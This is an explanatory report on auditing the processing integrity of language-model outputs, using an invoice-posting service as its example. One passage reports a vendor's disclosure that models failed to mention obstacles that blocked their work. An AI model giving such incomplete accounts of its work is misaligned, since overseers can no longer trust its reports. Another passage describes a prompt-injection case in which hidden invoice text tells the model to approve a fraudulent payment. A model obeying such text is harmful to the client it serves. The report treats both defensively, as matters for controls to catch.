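# Assuring the processing integrity of generative model outputs

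## What processing integrity means and how a model's output varies

Processing integrity is an auditing term for the proper working of an information system. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for accountants in the United States, has treated it as one of the qualities an auditor can examine in a system since at least its *Suitable Trust Services Criteria and Illustrations* (2003). The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) gives the current definition: "System processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized to meet the entity's objectives." The entity is the organization that runs the system. The AICPA adds that the system should serve its purpose without error, delay, omission, or unauthorized or accidental manipulation.

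Suppose a bookkeeping service uses a language model to read 10,000 supplier invoices and post each one to a client's ledger. The client has agreed to accept wrong postings on up to 1% of the invoices. Processing is complete if every invoice reaches the ledger exactly once. It is valid if every posting records a real purchase, and accurate if the supplier, amount, date and account match the invoice. It is timely if the postings arrive before the client closes its books for the month, and authorized if someone with the power to approve the postings did so.

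Auditors developed these ideas for conventional programs, which process similar transactions the same way. If a payroll program computes the right tax on one salary, it will do so again for an identical salary, and an auditor who knows the rule can check the result by recalculating it. A language model, however, can process an invoice correctly once and incorrectly later the same day, even if nobody has changed anything in between.

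### SOC 2 reports

Companies usually encounter the term "processing integrity" in a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant examines the controls of a service organization, which is a company that provides services to other companies. Controls are the manual or automated procedures that prevent errors or detect and correct them. The accountant evaluates them against the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A set of common criteria applies to all five categories, and every category except security also has its own criteria.

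A SOC 2 report does not have to cover processing integrity. In *SOC 2 Academy*, the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice treats security as the category that applies to everyone and advises adding processing integrity when clients rely on the quality and accuracy of the data a service processes for them.

Reports come in two types. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a type 2 report contains a description of the system, a written assertion by management, the auditor's opinion, and the tests of controls with their results. The opinion covers both the design of the controls and their operation over a stated period. A type 1 report omits the tests and any opinion on whether the controls worked in practice. The AICPA restricts both types to readers who know enough about the system to interpret them, such as its customers and their auditors.

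METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is a published example. It covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In the opinion of the auditor, Insight Assurance, METR's controls were suitably designed on August 1, 2025 to provide reasonable assurance that METR would meet its security commitments. This opinion depends on the controls operating effectively and on Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applying its own controls, which Insight Assurance did not examine. The platform also scores AI models, but METR chose only the security category for the report, so the opinion does not cover whether the scores are correct.

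### The five criteria, PI1.1 to PI1.5

Five criteria apply specifically to processing integrity. The right-hand column below illustrates each one with an example from the invoice batch. The examples are not the AICPA's.

| Criterion | What the organization must do | In the invoice batch |
|---|---|---|
| PI1.1 | Obtain, use and pass on good information about the aims of the processing, including definitions of the data and specifications of the service | A list of the fields that the model must extract, the account codes it may use and the share of errors that the client accepts |
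| PI1.2 | Have policies and procedures over inputs, including their completeness and accuracy | A count of the invoices received, and a check for illegible scans and duplicates |
| PI1.3 | Have policies and procedures over the processing itself | A log of each run, and a step that finds and corrects misreadings |
| PI1.4 | Have policies and procedures to deliver output completely, accurately and on time, in accordance with specifications | A comparison of the ledger total with the total on the invoices |
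| PI1.5 | Have policies and procedures to store inputs, work in progress and outputs completely and accurately | Safe storage of the scans, the model's raw answers and the postings |

Four of the five processing integrity criteria are about "policies and procedures", and PI1.1 is about information. None includes an error rate or other numerical target for the outputs, so an organization has to set its own.

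### Accurate to a specification

The figure belongs under the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", which recurs throughout the criteria. The phrase's meaning depends on the engagement. In SOC 2, the AICPA ties it to the organization's system requirements and its commitments to customers. Commitments are declarations about how the system will perform, and they generally appear in contracts, service level agreements and public statements. A commitment may apply to every customer or to only one. System requirements describe how the system must function for the organization to keep its commitments and comply with laws and industry guidelines.

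"Accurate" therefore means accurate to some specification. If 80 of the 10,000 postings are wrong, the bookkeeping service has met a contract that tolerates 1% errors, but it would have breached one that promised a correct posting for every invoice. The specification also has to define a wrong posting. A model may drop the "Ltd" from a supplier's name, or post a delivery charge to the account for goods, and whether these are errors depends on what the parties wrote down. Writing such definitions is feasible for an invoice because it has fields. A summary of a contract or a research report has no such list of fields, so its specification is much harder to write.

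The weakness of this arrangement is that management makes the commitments. A company that promises little can meet its objectives with a poor system, and one that promises only "AI-assisted bookkeeping" gives an auditor almost nothing to measure against. The AICPA addressed this problem when it revised its guidance in 2022. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the new guidance stresses describing the principal commitments in enough detail in the report itself, and that a pointer to a description published elsewhere is often insufficient.

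PI1.1 has a provision that suits generative models well despite its age. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, characteristics for management and the auditor to consider. One under PI1.1 applies when an organization provides data as part of a service. It calls for a definition of the data that includes the population of events covered, the sources, the units, the period, and the accuracy or precision of measurement. The definition also includes "the uncertainty or confidence interval inherent in each data element and in the population". A data element is a single field; the AICPA's example is the price of the last trade in a company's stock on a given day.

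For the bookkeeping service, this would mean two kinds of figure. The first is the probability that a single field is right, such as the amount posted for an invoice. The second is an error rate for the whole batch, for instance that between 0.4% and 0.9% of the amounts are wrong. The client can use the first to decide which invoices to recheck and the second to decide whether to accept the batch.

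Two facts limit how far the provision can be relied on. Points of focus are optional, so an organization can satisfy PI1.1 without addressing this one. The wording quoted here is also from the March 2020 version, and the AICPA revised its points of focus in 2022, though this one seems to have survived. EY reported that the criteria themselves had not changed, and the revisions it highlighted included none to processing integrity. Cloudaware's *PI1.1-2 Defines Data Necessary to Support a Product or Service*, a software vendor's undated copy of the point of focus, retains the uncertainty or confidence interval, and its small differences from the 2020 text suggest that it follows the later revision. According to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, the AICPA still offered the 2022 text for download on November 1, 2026, but *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria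 update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA is now consulting on a replacement.

### Claims about controls and claims about outputs

A control-level claim is a statement that the controls around a system were well designed and worked. Insight Assurance's opinion on METR is a control-level claim that covers only the design of the controls. An output-level claim is a statement about the outputs, for example that no more than 1% of these postings are wrong, or that every posting passed a stated check.

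The two come closest in a type 2 report on processing integrity, where the auditor gives an opinion that the controls operated well enough to provide reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments. If one of those commitments is a 1% error rate, the opinion bears on that rate indirectly. The auditor has not measured or vouched for the rate, but has gathered enough evidence to be reasonably sure that the controls provided reasonable assurance of meeting it. Insight Assurance's report uses the phrase "reasonable assurance" at both levels.

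Errors can pass through that gap. Suppose the service has a clerk check every invoice above $10,000, and the clerk never misses one. An auditor would find that the control worked perfectly, but it would have no effect on the smaller invoices, where most of the misreadings may be. A batch can also be free of errors with hardly any controls.

Some auditors argue that audits of systems that include AI should focus on controls. Ben Burkett, a partner at the audit firm Linford & Co, points out that auditors of traditional systems can recalculate processed items and trace them to their sources, but AI systems do not consistently reproduce their outputs, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular result. He advises clients that "you have to trust the controls surrounding it". Recommended controls include model testing, change management, monitoring for drift and human approval of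 important outputs.

An auditor who cannot make a model repeat its answer, or check the process that led to it, can still check some outputs directly. For an invoice, the auditor can compare the posted amount with the amount on the invoice. The case for relying on controls is stronger where no such comparison exists, as with a forecast, or where the comparison would take as much work as doing the task by hand.

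The level of assurance depends on the kind of engagement. In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and gives an opinion. Professional standards do not define this level as a percentage, so it is not equivalent to a 95% confidence interval. A review involves less work and gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly makes inquiries and compares figures, then reports whether they found anything that calls for a material change. The *Journal of Accountancy* calls this result a "conclusion" rather than an "opinion."

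In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant gives neither. The parties agree on specific steps, the accountant carries them out and reports the findings, and the readers decide what the findings mean. The client in the example might ask an accountant to compare 300 postings with their invoices. The accountant would report that two amounts differed, but would not say whether the batch was acceptable.

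SOC 2 reports are examinations. The AICPA also allows agreed-upon procedures under the Trust Services Criteria but rules out reviews, because its standards forbid accountants to review internal control. An error rate is not internal control, so the prohibition does not appear to cover claims about a model's outputs. The criteria for judging such a claim would still have to meet the AICPA's definition of suitable, which includes permitting "reasonably consistent measurements", so two competent people who check the same posting against the specification should nearly always agree on whether it is wrong.

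### How a language model draws its text

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far, which includes the instructions, the invoice and whatever it has already written. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

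The conversion usually includes a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose a smudge on an invoice leaves three candidates for one digit of the amount: 8 with a score of 4, 3 with a score of 2, and 6 with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes 8 in about 84% of runs, 3 in 11% and 6 in 4%. The share of 8 rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 63% at 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score.

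Lowering the temperature makes a model's output vary less but does not necessarily make it more accurate. If the digit on the paper is an 8, which the model favors, a lower temperature reduces mistakes. If it is a 3, the model gets it right about one time in nine at a temperature of 1 and never at zero. Setting the temperature to zero may thus make an occasional error happen every time. The output may still vary even then, because of numerical effects in the hardware and software.

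Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a text. If a posting takes 30 tokens and the most likely token has a 99.9% chance at each step, the model picks the most likely token every time in about 97% of runs. Across 10,000 invoices, roughly 300 postings would contain at least one less likely token. Many of these differences would be harmless, such as an extra space or another way of writing a date, but some would be wrong amounts. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is sampled too and can change what follows.

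The 84% is the share of runs in which the model writes an 8. It does not measure how often the invoice really shows an 8 in such cases, which the service can find out only by comparing many of the model's readings with the correct ones. These probabilities are therefore not the uncertainty figures that PI1.1 mentions.

Once the model has finished a batch, each of the 10,000 postings is right or wrong, and the batch's error rate is fixed even if nobody knows it. Next month's rate may differ because the model will sample new outputs for new invoices, and the model itself may have changed. A claim about a finished batch therefore needs different evidence from a claim about how the system will perform, and a client who hears that the service is "99% accurate" cannot tell which claim the service is making. The bookkeeping service, like anyone else who sells or relies on a generative model's outputs,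 faces the question of which output-level claims it can support and with what evidence.

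## Financial-system controls applied to a batch of invoices read by a model

Accountants developed controls to find errors in large batches of transactions, because clerks misread figures, lose papers and enter the same bill twice. Many of these controls also work on a model's postings. How much a control can prove about the 10,000 invoices depends largely on whether it uses information that did not pass through the model.

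### Counts, totals and sequence checks

Before the model reads the invoices, a short program should list the files received and number them from 1 to 10,000. After the run, each number should appear exactly once, either in the ledger or on a list of invoices that the service has set aside. Accountants call this a sequence check. It is stricter than a count, which still matches if the model drops one invoice and posts another twice.

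A model's report that it has finished is poor evidence of completeness. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An invoice reader that cannot open a file could likewise fail to mention it. Better instructions would make this rarer, but the service still could not tell from the model's report whether this month's batch was complete. It can check with little effort by counting the files before the run and comparing that count with the output.

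The count covers files, though, and one scan may contain two invoices, while a long invoice may arrive as three files. The count also misses any invoice that the supplier sent to the wrong address. To find those, the service has to check other records, such as suppliers' monthly statements or the client's list of goods received without an invoice.

A control total is the sum of the amounts in a batch, which someone calculates before processing and compares with the sum afterwards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, notes in its *Auditing Standard No. 2* that a company that sends its payroll records to an outside processor may check a control total to confirm that the processor handled all of them. A hash total works the same way on a field whose sum means nothing, such as the supplier number.

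The table below shows five invoices processed in two runs. In run A the model omits an invoice, and in run B it misreads two amounts.

| Invoice | Supplier number | Amount on invoice | Posted in run A | Posted in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | $1,230 | $1,230 | $1,280 |
| 2 | 340 | $480 | $480 | $480 |
| 3 | 217 | $3,615 | $3,615 | $3,615 |
| 4 | 588 | $920 | missing | $920 |
| 5 | 462 | $2,085 | $2,085 | $2,035 |
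| Count | | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Control total | | $8,330 | $7,410 | $8,330 |
| Hash total of supplier numbers | | 1,824 | 1,236 | 1,824 |

All three checks fail in run A, and the $920 difference points to invoice 4. In run B, the model reads a 3 as an 8 on invoice 1 and an 8 as a 3 on invoice 5. Invoice 1 is posted $50 too high and invoice 5 $50 too low, so every check passes even though two of the five postings are wrong. A posting to the wrong expense account would also pass, since none of the three figures depends on the account.

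If 80 of the 10,000 amounts are wrong, the errors will almost certainly not cancel exactly, so the overall total will disagree. The difference will show only the net error, not which invoices are wrong. Checking totals for smaller groups narrows the search. If the errors fall at random and the service splits the batch into 200 groups of 50, about 66 groups will contain a wrong amount, and staff will have to recheck about 3,300 invoices. With groups of 10, about 77 groups will contain one, and staff will have to recheck about 770 invoices.

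An independent total to compare with the postings is hard to obtain. In older batch systems, a clerk added up the invoices on an adding machine before data entry. If the service calculates the total from the model's own readings, it will match the postings even if the model misread the invoices. If a clerk keys in 10,000 amounts to produce an independent total, the service pays for most of the work it wanted the model to do. The service can avoid both problems by using amounts that somebody has already recorded for another purpose.

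### Checks on each invoice

Purchase orders are the usual source of independent amounts for checking the model's output. In a three-way match, a program compares the invoice with the client's order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The match serves as a control total for a batch of one invoice, and neither the order nor the warehouse record depends on the model.

The PCAOB describes a typical system in an example for auditors. The software rejects an invoice that has no matching order and receipt, an invoice from a supplier who is not on the approved list, and a second invoice with the same supplier and number. It also rejects any invoice that differs from the order by more than 10 pieces or $1,000. Each week, an employee reviews a report of everything that failed to match.

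Tolerances like that one suit disputes over price and quantity between buyers and suppliers, but they are too loose to find misread digits. Both errors in run B would pass a $1,000 tolerance. A tolerance of a few cents would catch both, but it would also flag many invoices that the model read correctly, because the supplier had added a delivery charge. The service has to choose between missed errors and extra work for its staff. Invoices for rent, electricity or legal advice often have no order or delivery record, so the match cannot check them.

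Edit checks are tests that need no second document. A program can confirm that the date exists, that the account code is on the client's list, and that the line items and tax add up to the total. The addition check helps catch misread digits, because an error in one number usually makes the sum differ from the total. Passing it is weaker evidence of accuracy for a language model than for older text-recognition software, because a language model can replace the line amount on the page with one that makes the sum work.

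Period cut-off is the rule that a cost belongs to the month in which the client received the goods or services. A model that reads 03/04 as March 4 when the supplier meant April 3 can put a cost in the wrong month. Checking against the warehouse's receipt date, if there is one, guards against this. Cut-off errors can also affect costs that have not yet been invoiced. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), gives the example of a model that estimated unbilled costs from past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the model stopped recording the cost for the months between bills. Staff found the omission only when they compared the month's figures with what they had expected.

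If an invoice fails a check but only the account is unclear, not the amount, the service can post it to a suspense account, a temporary account in the ledger that holds an amount until someone decides where it belongs. If the amount is in doubt, the invoice should wait in a queue for a clerk. A service that reports only on the invoices it posted automatically can look very accurate while hundreds of difficult ones pile up, so the client should see how many are waiting and for how long. A sudden jump in exceptions can also indicate a problem. Burkett of Linford & Co describes a model that starts rejecting legitimate supplier payments after a change in data format, which a report of exceptions should reveal before it affects the accounts.

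### The Clark-Wilson model

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) turned accounting practice into a general model of computer security. Military systems at the time were designed mainly to keep secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error in their records, and so need different rules.

In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only through approved programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. Clark and Wilson call such a change a well-formed transaction. The standard example is double-entry bookkeeping, in which every entry in one account requires a balancing entry in another. Separate verification procedures periodically check that all the data is in a valid state, and every program records what it did in an append-only log.

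The model also requires separation of duty. Whoever certifies a program may not run it, and a different person must handle each step of a purchase: approving the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and approving the payment. This prevents a dishonest employee from completing a false purchase alone.

One of their rules fits language models well. A program that accepts data from outside the system, such as text typed at a keyboard, must either convert every possible value into valid data or reject it. The bookkeeping service can treat its model as an outside source. The model proposes a supplier, amount, date and account, but never writes to the ledger. A small posting program runs the edit checks and the three-way match, then posts the invoice or sends it to a clerk.

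Under this arrangement, someone has to certify the posting program, which is short and follows fixed rules, but not the model. The arrangement also limits the damage from a malicious invoice. If a fraudster hides text in an invoice instructing the model to approve a payment to a new bank account, and the model approves the payment, the posting program still requires an order and a receipt. It also takes the bank details from the client's supplier file, which the model cannot change.

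Both wrong postings in run B are well-formed, so validity in this sense does not guarantee that a posting is true. Clark and Wilson knew that a computer cannot by itself ensure that its records match the outside world, so they relied on separation of duty and on physical checks, such as counting the goods in a warehouse. For an invoice without an order, the equivalent check is for a person to compare the posting with the document.

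Separation of duty works because two people seldom make the same mistake on the same document unless they conspire. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake when they read the same smudged scan, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people. A different model may help more, to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's.

### What ordinary code can establish

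The controls described so far give the service good evidence on some of the five parts of processing integrity and little on others. The middle column of the table below lists what conventional programs can establish, either without relying on the model's reading of an invoice or by checking that reading against an independent record.

| Property | What ordinary code can establish | What remains open |
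|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every file received is in the ledger or awaiting a clerk, exactly once | Invoices that never arrived, and scans that contain more than one |
| Valid | An approved supplier, an order and a receipt exist, and no earlier posting has the same invoice number | Purchases without an order, and orders or receipts that are themselves false |
| Accurate | The amount agrees with the order within the tolerance, and the account code is a permitted one | Amounts without an order, errors within the tolerance, and the choice among permitted accounts |
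| Timely | The time of each posting, compared with the client's closing date | The correct month for services without a delivery record |
| Authorized | A person with the right to approve the order or posting did so under their own login | Whether that person looked at what they approved |

The controls work best for completeness and timeliness, which the program can check using only files and clocks, and worst for accuracy. If 7,000 of the 10,000 invoices have orders, the match checks only those 7,000. A 1% error limit for the batch allows 100 wrong postings, which could all be among the remaining 3,000. For those invoices, either a person must check each one or the service must estimate the error rate from a sample.

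### The test of one and benchmarking

An auditor who examines the service must also decide how many times to test each control. For conventional software, once can be enough. In the PCAOB's example of a computerized three-way match, the auditor tries to enter an invoice without an order, a duplicate, an invoice outside the tolerance and an invoice from an unknown supplier. The system rejects each one, and the auditor concludes that the control works. The PCAOB calls this testing on a "test-of-one basis" and justifies it by saying that a computer "is deemed to operate in a systematic manner".

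The same document also describes a version in which clerks do the matching by hand. The auditor selects 25 payments and repeats the match for each, because a clerk's initials on an invoice do not prove that the clerk read it carefully. After one failure the auditor runs more tests, and after a second the auditor concludes that the control is ineffective. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* states the general rule that an auditor who plans to rely on a manual control should test whether people apply it consistently.

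The PCAOB has since replaced *Auditing Standard No. 2* with *AS 2201*. Appendix B of the current standard does not mention the test of one, but it allows a related practice called benchmarking. Once an auditor has tested a fully automated control, the auditor may rely on that result in later years without repeating the test. To do so, the auditor must continue to test the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations and find them effective, and must verify that the automated control has not changed since it was last tested.

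To decide whether benchmarking suits a program, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether they can match the control to a defined program, how often the application changes, and whether a reliable report exists of the dates on which the company's programs were compiled. It regards purchased software as especially suitable when the vendor does not let customers alter the code. The baseline eventually expires, but the PCAOB does not set a period. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, says practitioners generally consider it appropriate to renew the baseline every three years, or sooner after significant configuration changes.

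Both practices assume that a program treats all transactions of the same kind alike until someone changes the program or its data. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB (2021), lists the ability to "consistently apply predefined business rules" first among the benefits of information technology for internal control. The assumption is sound for a rule that rejects duplicate invoices, because one test shows what the rule does and its performance does not decline with repetition.

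A test of one assumes that a program handles all transactions of the same kind alike. This assumption does not hold for a language model, even if it gives identical answers to identical inputs. An auditor can read a conventional program's rules and list the kinds of transaction it distinguishes, but cannot do this for a model. The model may read one invoice from a supplier correctly and misread the next because of a stamp, a fold or an unusual layout, and the auditor cannot know in advance which differences matter. A model that misreads 1% of invoices passes a test of one 99 times out of 100, and a model that misreads 20% still passes 80 times out of 100.

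Benchmarking also fails because a hosted model runs on its vendor's computers, and the customer usually has no compilation date to inspect. Customers cannot alter the model, which counts in favor of purchased software, but this gives little assurance if the vendor can. The service's own staff can also change the results by editing a prompt, and they may not think of that as changing a program.

Auditors can still use the test of one and benchmarking on the posting program, the match and the sequence check, but they should set a new baseline for these controls when a model replaces clerks. The PCAOB warns that a control may depend on assumptions about its input and gives the example of a program that expects only positive amounts and fails when credits appear. A posting program written to catch clerks' typing errors may similarly miss a model's errors, such as a real order number that does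 not appear on the invoice. For the model itself, auditors need evidence closer to what they gather about clerks, with a sample large enough for the error rate in question.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

American companies and their auditors commonly use COSO's internal control framework to judge controls over financial reporting. COSO's 2026 guidance applies the framework to generative models. COSO observes that these models are probabilistic and "can be confidently wrong", so it advises companies to treat outputs as claims that need validation.

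COSO gives invoice reading as one example, for which it suggests confidence thresholds, human review of new invoice layouts, monthly samples to measure accuracy, and agreed times for clearing the exception queue. In another example, a model reconciles accounts and posts automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results to confirm that accuracy has not fallen. COSO also wants one group of people to configure the model and another to approve its outputs.

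Like a token's probability, a confidence score does not show how often the model is right, so a threshold of 95% may let through far more than 5% errors. The service has to validate the threshold by testing it against correct readings, and test it again when conditions change. In one of COSO's illustrations, a model found termination clauses reliably in clean PDF contracts but much less reliably in scanned faxes, and a vendor's update to its text-recognition software later made the results worse.

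COSO asks for more evidence when a company relies on a model, which means using the model's output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. If a manager approves postings by looking only at the model's matches, the company is relying on the model. It should then document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it samples and resolves exceptions, and keep the evidence. If an employee redoes the matching for all the items or a sample, COSO does not count this as reliance, and the company may need less evidence.

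That boundary seems to give sampling too much credit. A company that repeats 5% of the matches still depends on the model for the other 95%. How much the company can infer about those from the sample depends on the sample's size and how it was chosen, and COSO's definition mentions neither.

COSO gives no figure for how many errors are too many. It expects companies to move from a single pass-or-fail test toward tolerances on several measures, including accuracy, data leakage and bias, and says that the definition of a control failure may have to change. The invoice batch's 1% limit fits this approach, but as with SOC 2 commitments, a company can set a limit that its model already meets. COSO also advises companies to ask first whether they need a generative model. If suppliers send invoices as structured data, a conventional program can copy the fields exactly.

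### Audit trails of model calls

If the client disputes a posting six months later, the service needs to know what happened in that run. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a tamper-evident, chronological record of technical events and management decisions. Their example is a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which version of the model was running, which prompt and settings were active, and who approved them. In many organizations, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

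For the invoice batch, each log entry could hold the serial number and a digital fingerprint of the scan, the model version, the prompt version and settings, the model's raw answer, the result of each check, and the name of anyone who approved or changed the posting. COSO recommends a similar record for areas of significant impact. A common way to reveal tampering is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that an entry changed later no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

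Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers kept in the same record as the technical data. This matters for the service because many harmful changes are decisions rather than faults. If error rates rose in May, a technical log might show that the tolerance went from $5 to $500 on April 28, but the service would also need a record of who approved the change and why.

An audit trail is strong evidence of how an invoice was processed but weak evidence that the output is correct. An investigator can compare the model's raw answer with the scan to tell whether the model misread the invoice or a later program altered a correct reading. The trail does not make the posting correct, however, and nobody learns of a misreading until someone opens the scan. The model version the trail records may also be only the name that the vendor's system returned.

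### Bank supervisors and models that are expected to err

US bank supervisors have long dealt with models that are never exactly right, such as those that forecast loan losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies held that validation can reduce a model's risk but not eliminate it. They told banks to have people independent of the developers challenge each model, and to compare its forecasts with what happened. A bank would normally investigate results that fell outside an expected range.

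This approach suits the invoice batch better than the test of one. A bank using it would assume that the model misreads some invoices, measure how many, and look for a cause when the rate moved outside the agreed range.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and the comparison of results with outcomes, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving".

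The agencies also exclude software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank ran the invoice system, the guidance would therefore cover neither the language model, because it is generative, nor the posting program, because it is not a model. The OCC also describes the guidance as unenforceable and says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

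The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative models. Three months later, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. A bank can still measure a generative model's errors as SR 11-7 recommended, but the guidance that replaced it does not call for this.

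## The same prompt run a thousand times: what reproducible output proves

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when its temperature is set to zero to remove the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of this. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

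All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. But each new token depends on all the text before it, so answers that differ in one place tend to differ more afterwards. When the lab replaced some of the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

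### How server load changes an answer

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the second 4 is lost the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model computes its token scores from a huge number of these sums.

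Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same bits every time. The lab concluded that language models' answers do not vary for the reason commonly given, which was that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order. In measurements reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), models on Nvidia GPUs also gave repeatable results unless the software used "atomic" operations, which modern serving software rarely does.

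The lab traced the variation to server load. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and computes them together. When there are many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. The split changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The effect is tiny and matters only when two tokens have scores so close that the rounding decides which is higher. The bookkeeping service may get two different readings of the same invoice because other customers sent more requests the second time.

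Batch invariance means that the result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the server batch. The lab achieved it by fixing the order of additions in the three kinds of operation where load could change that order. In one of them, standard software might divide 1,000 items evenly among however many cores it uses, while the lab's method always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

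Fixing the order slows the software somewhat. In a separate test on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

### Deterministic serving in production

Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, SGLang and vLLM, soon offered deterministic modes. SGLang adopted the lab's approach the same month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. vLLM's documentation page on *batch invariance* now lists hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, whereas an earlier version covered only recent Nvidia chips.

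Deterministic modes can be slow. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large offline jobs. In another test, one request that needed deterministic output slowed a batch of 11 requests from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their system generates tokens at full speed. For requests that need determinism, it then recomputes the tokens in fixed-size groups and discards whatever follows the first mismatch. The same batch ran at 911 tokens per second on this system.

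The bookkeeping service would want all 10,000 readings to be repeatable, which is the hardest case for this design. *CoRun* (2026), which presents a rival method that pads server batches to a fixed shape, reports that LLM-42 ran slower than ordinary batch-invariant software when every request had to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues had found LLM-42 faster in most of their own tests, so which is faster probably depends on the workload.

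Making output reproducible now slows serving less than it used to. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observed that serving software also uses the load to choose which arithmetic program to run, and that fixing a few of these choices in advance makes output reproducible if the programs are batch-invariant. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. It can also reproduce random sampling from a stored seed. In a test at a temperature of 1, 512 answers stayed bit-for-bit identical under different server loads. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes batch-invariant programs built into both training and serving "with minimal performance overhead".

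Speed is therefore a weak reason to accept varying output, at least for a company that runs its own model. A customer of a hosted model depends on the vendor to offer reproducible output. An exact match also requires the same deployment, including the model, GPU type and software version, so a service that upgrades its hardware may be unable to reproduce last year's postings.

### Output drift in financial tasks

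In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured repeatability on work closer to bookkeeping. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about the annual filings of three large US banks, writing structured messages to clients, and turning questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2, making 480 runs in total. The table shows how often the outputs were identical at a temperature of zero.

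| Model | Bank filings | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

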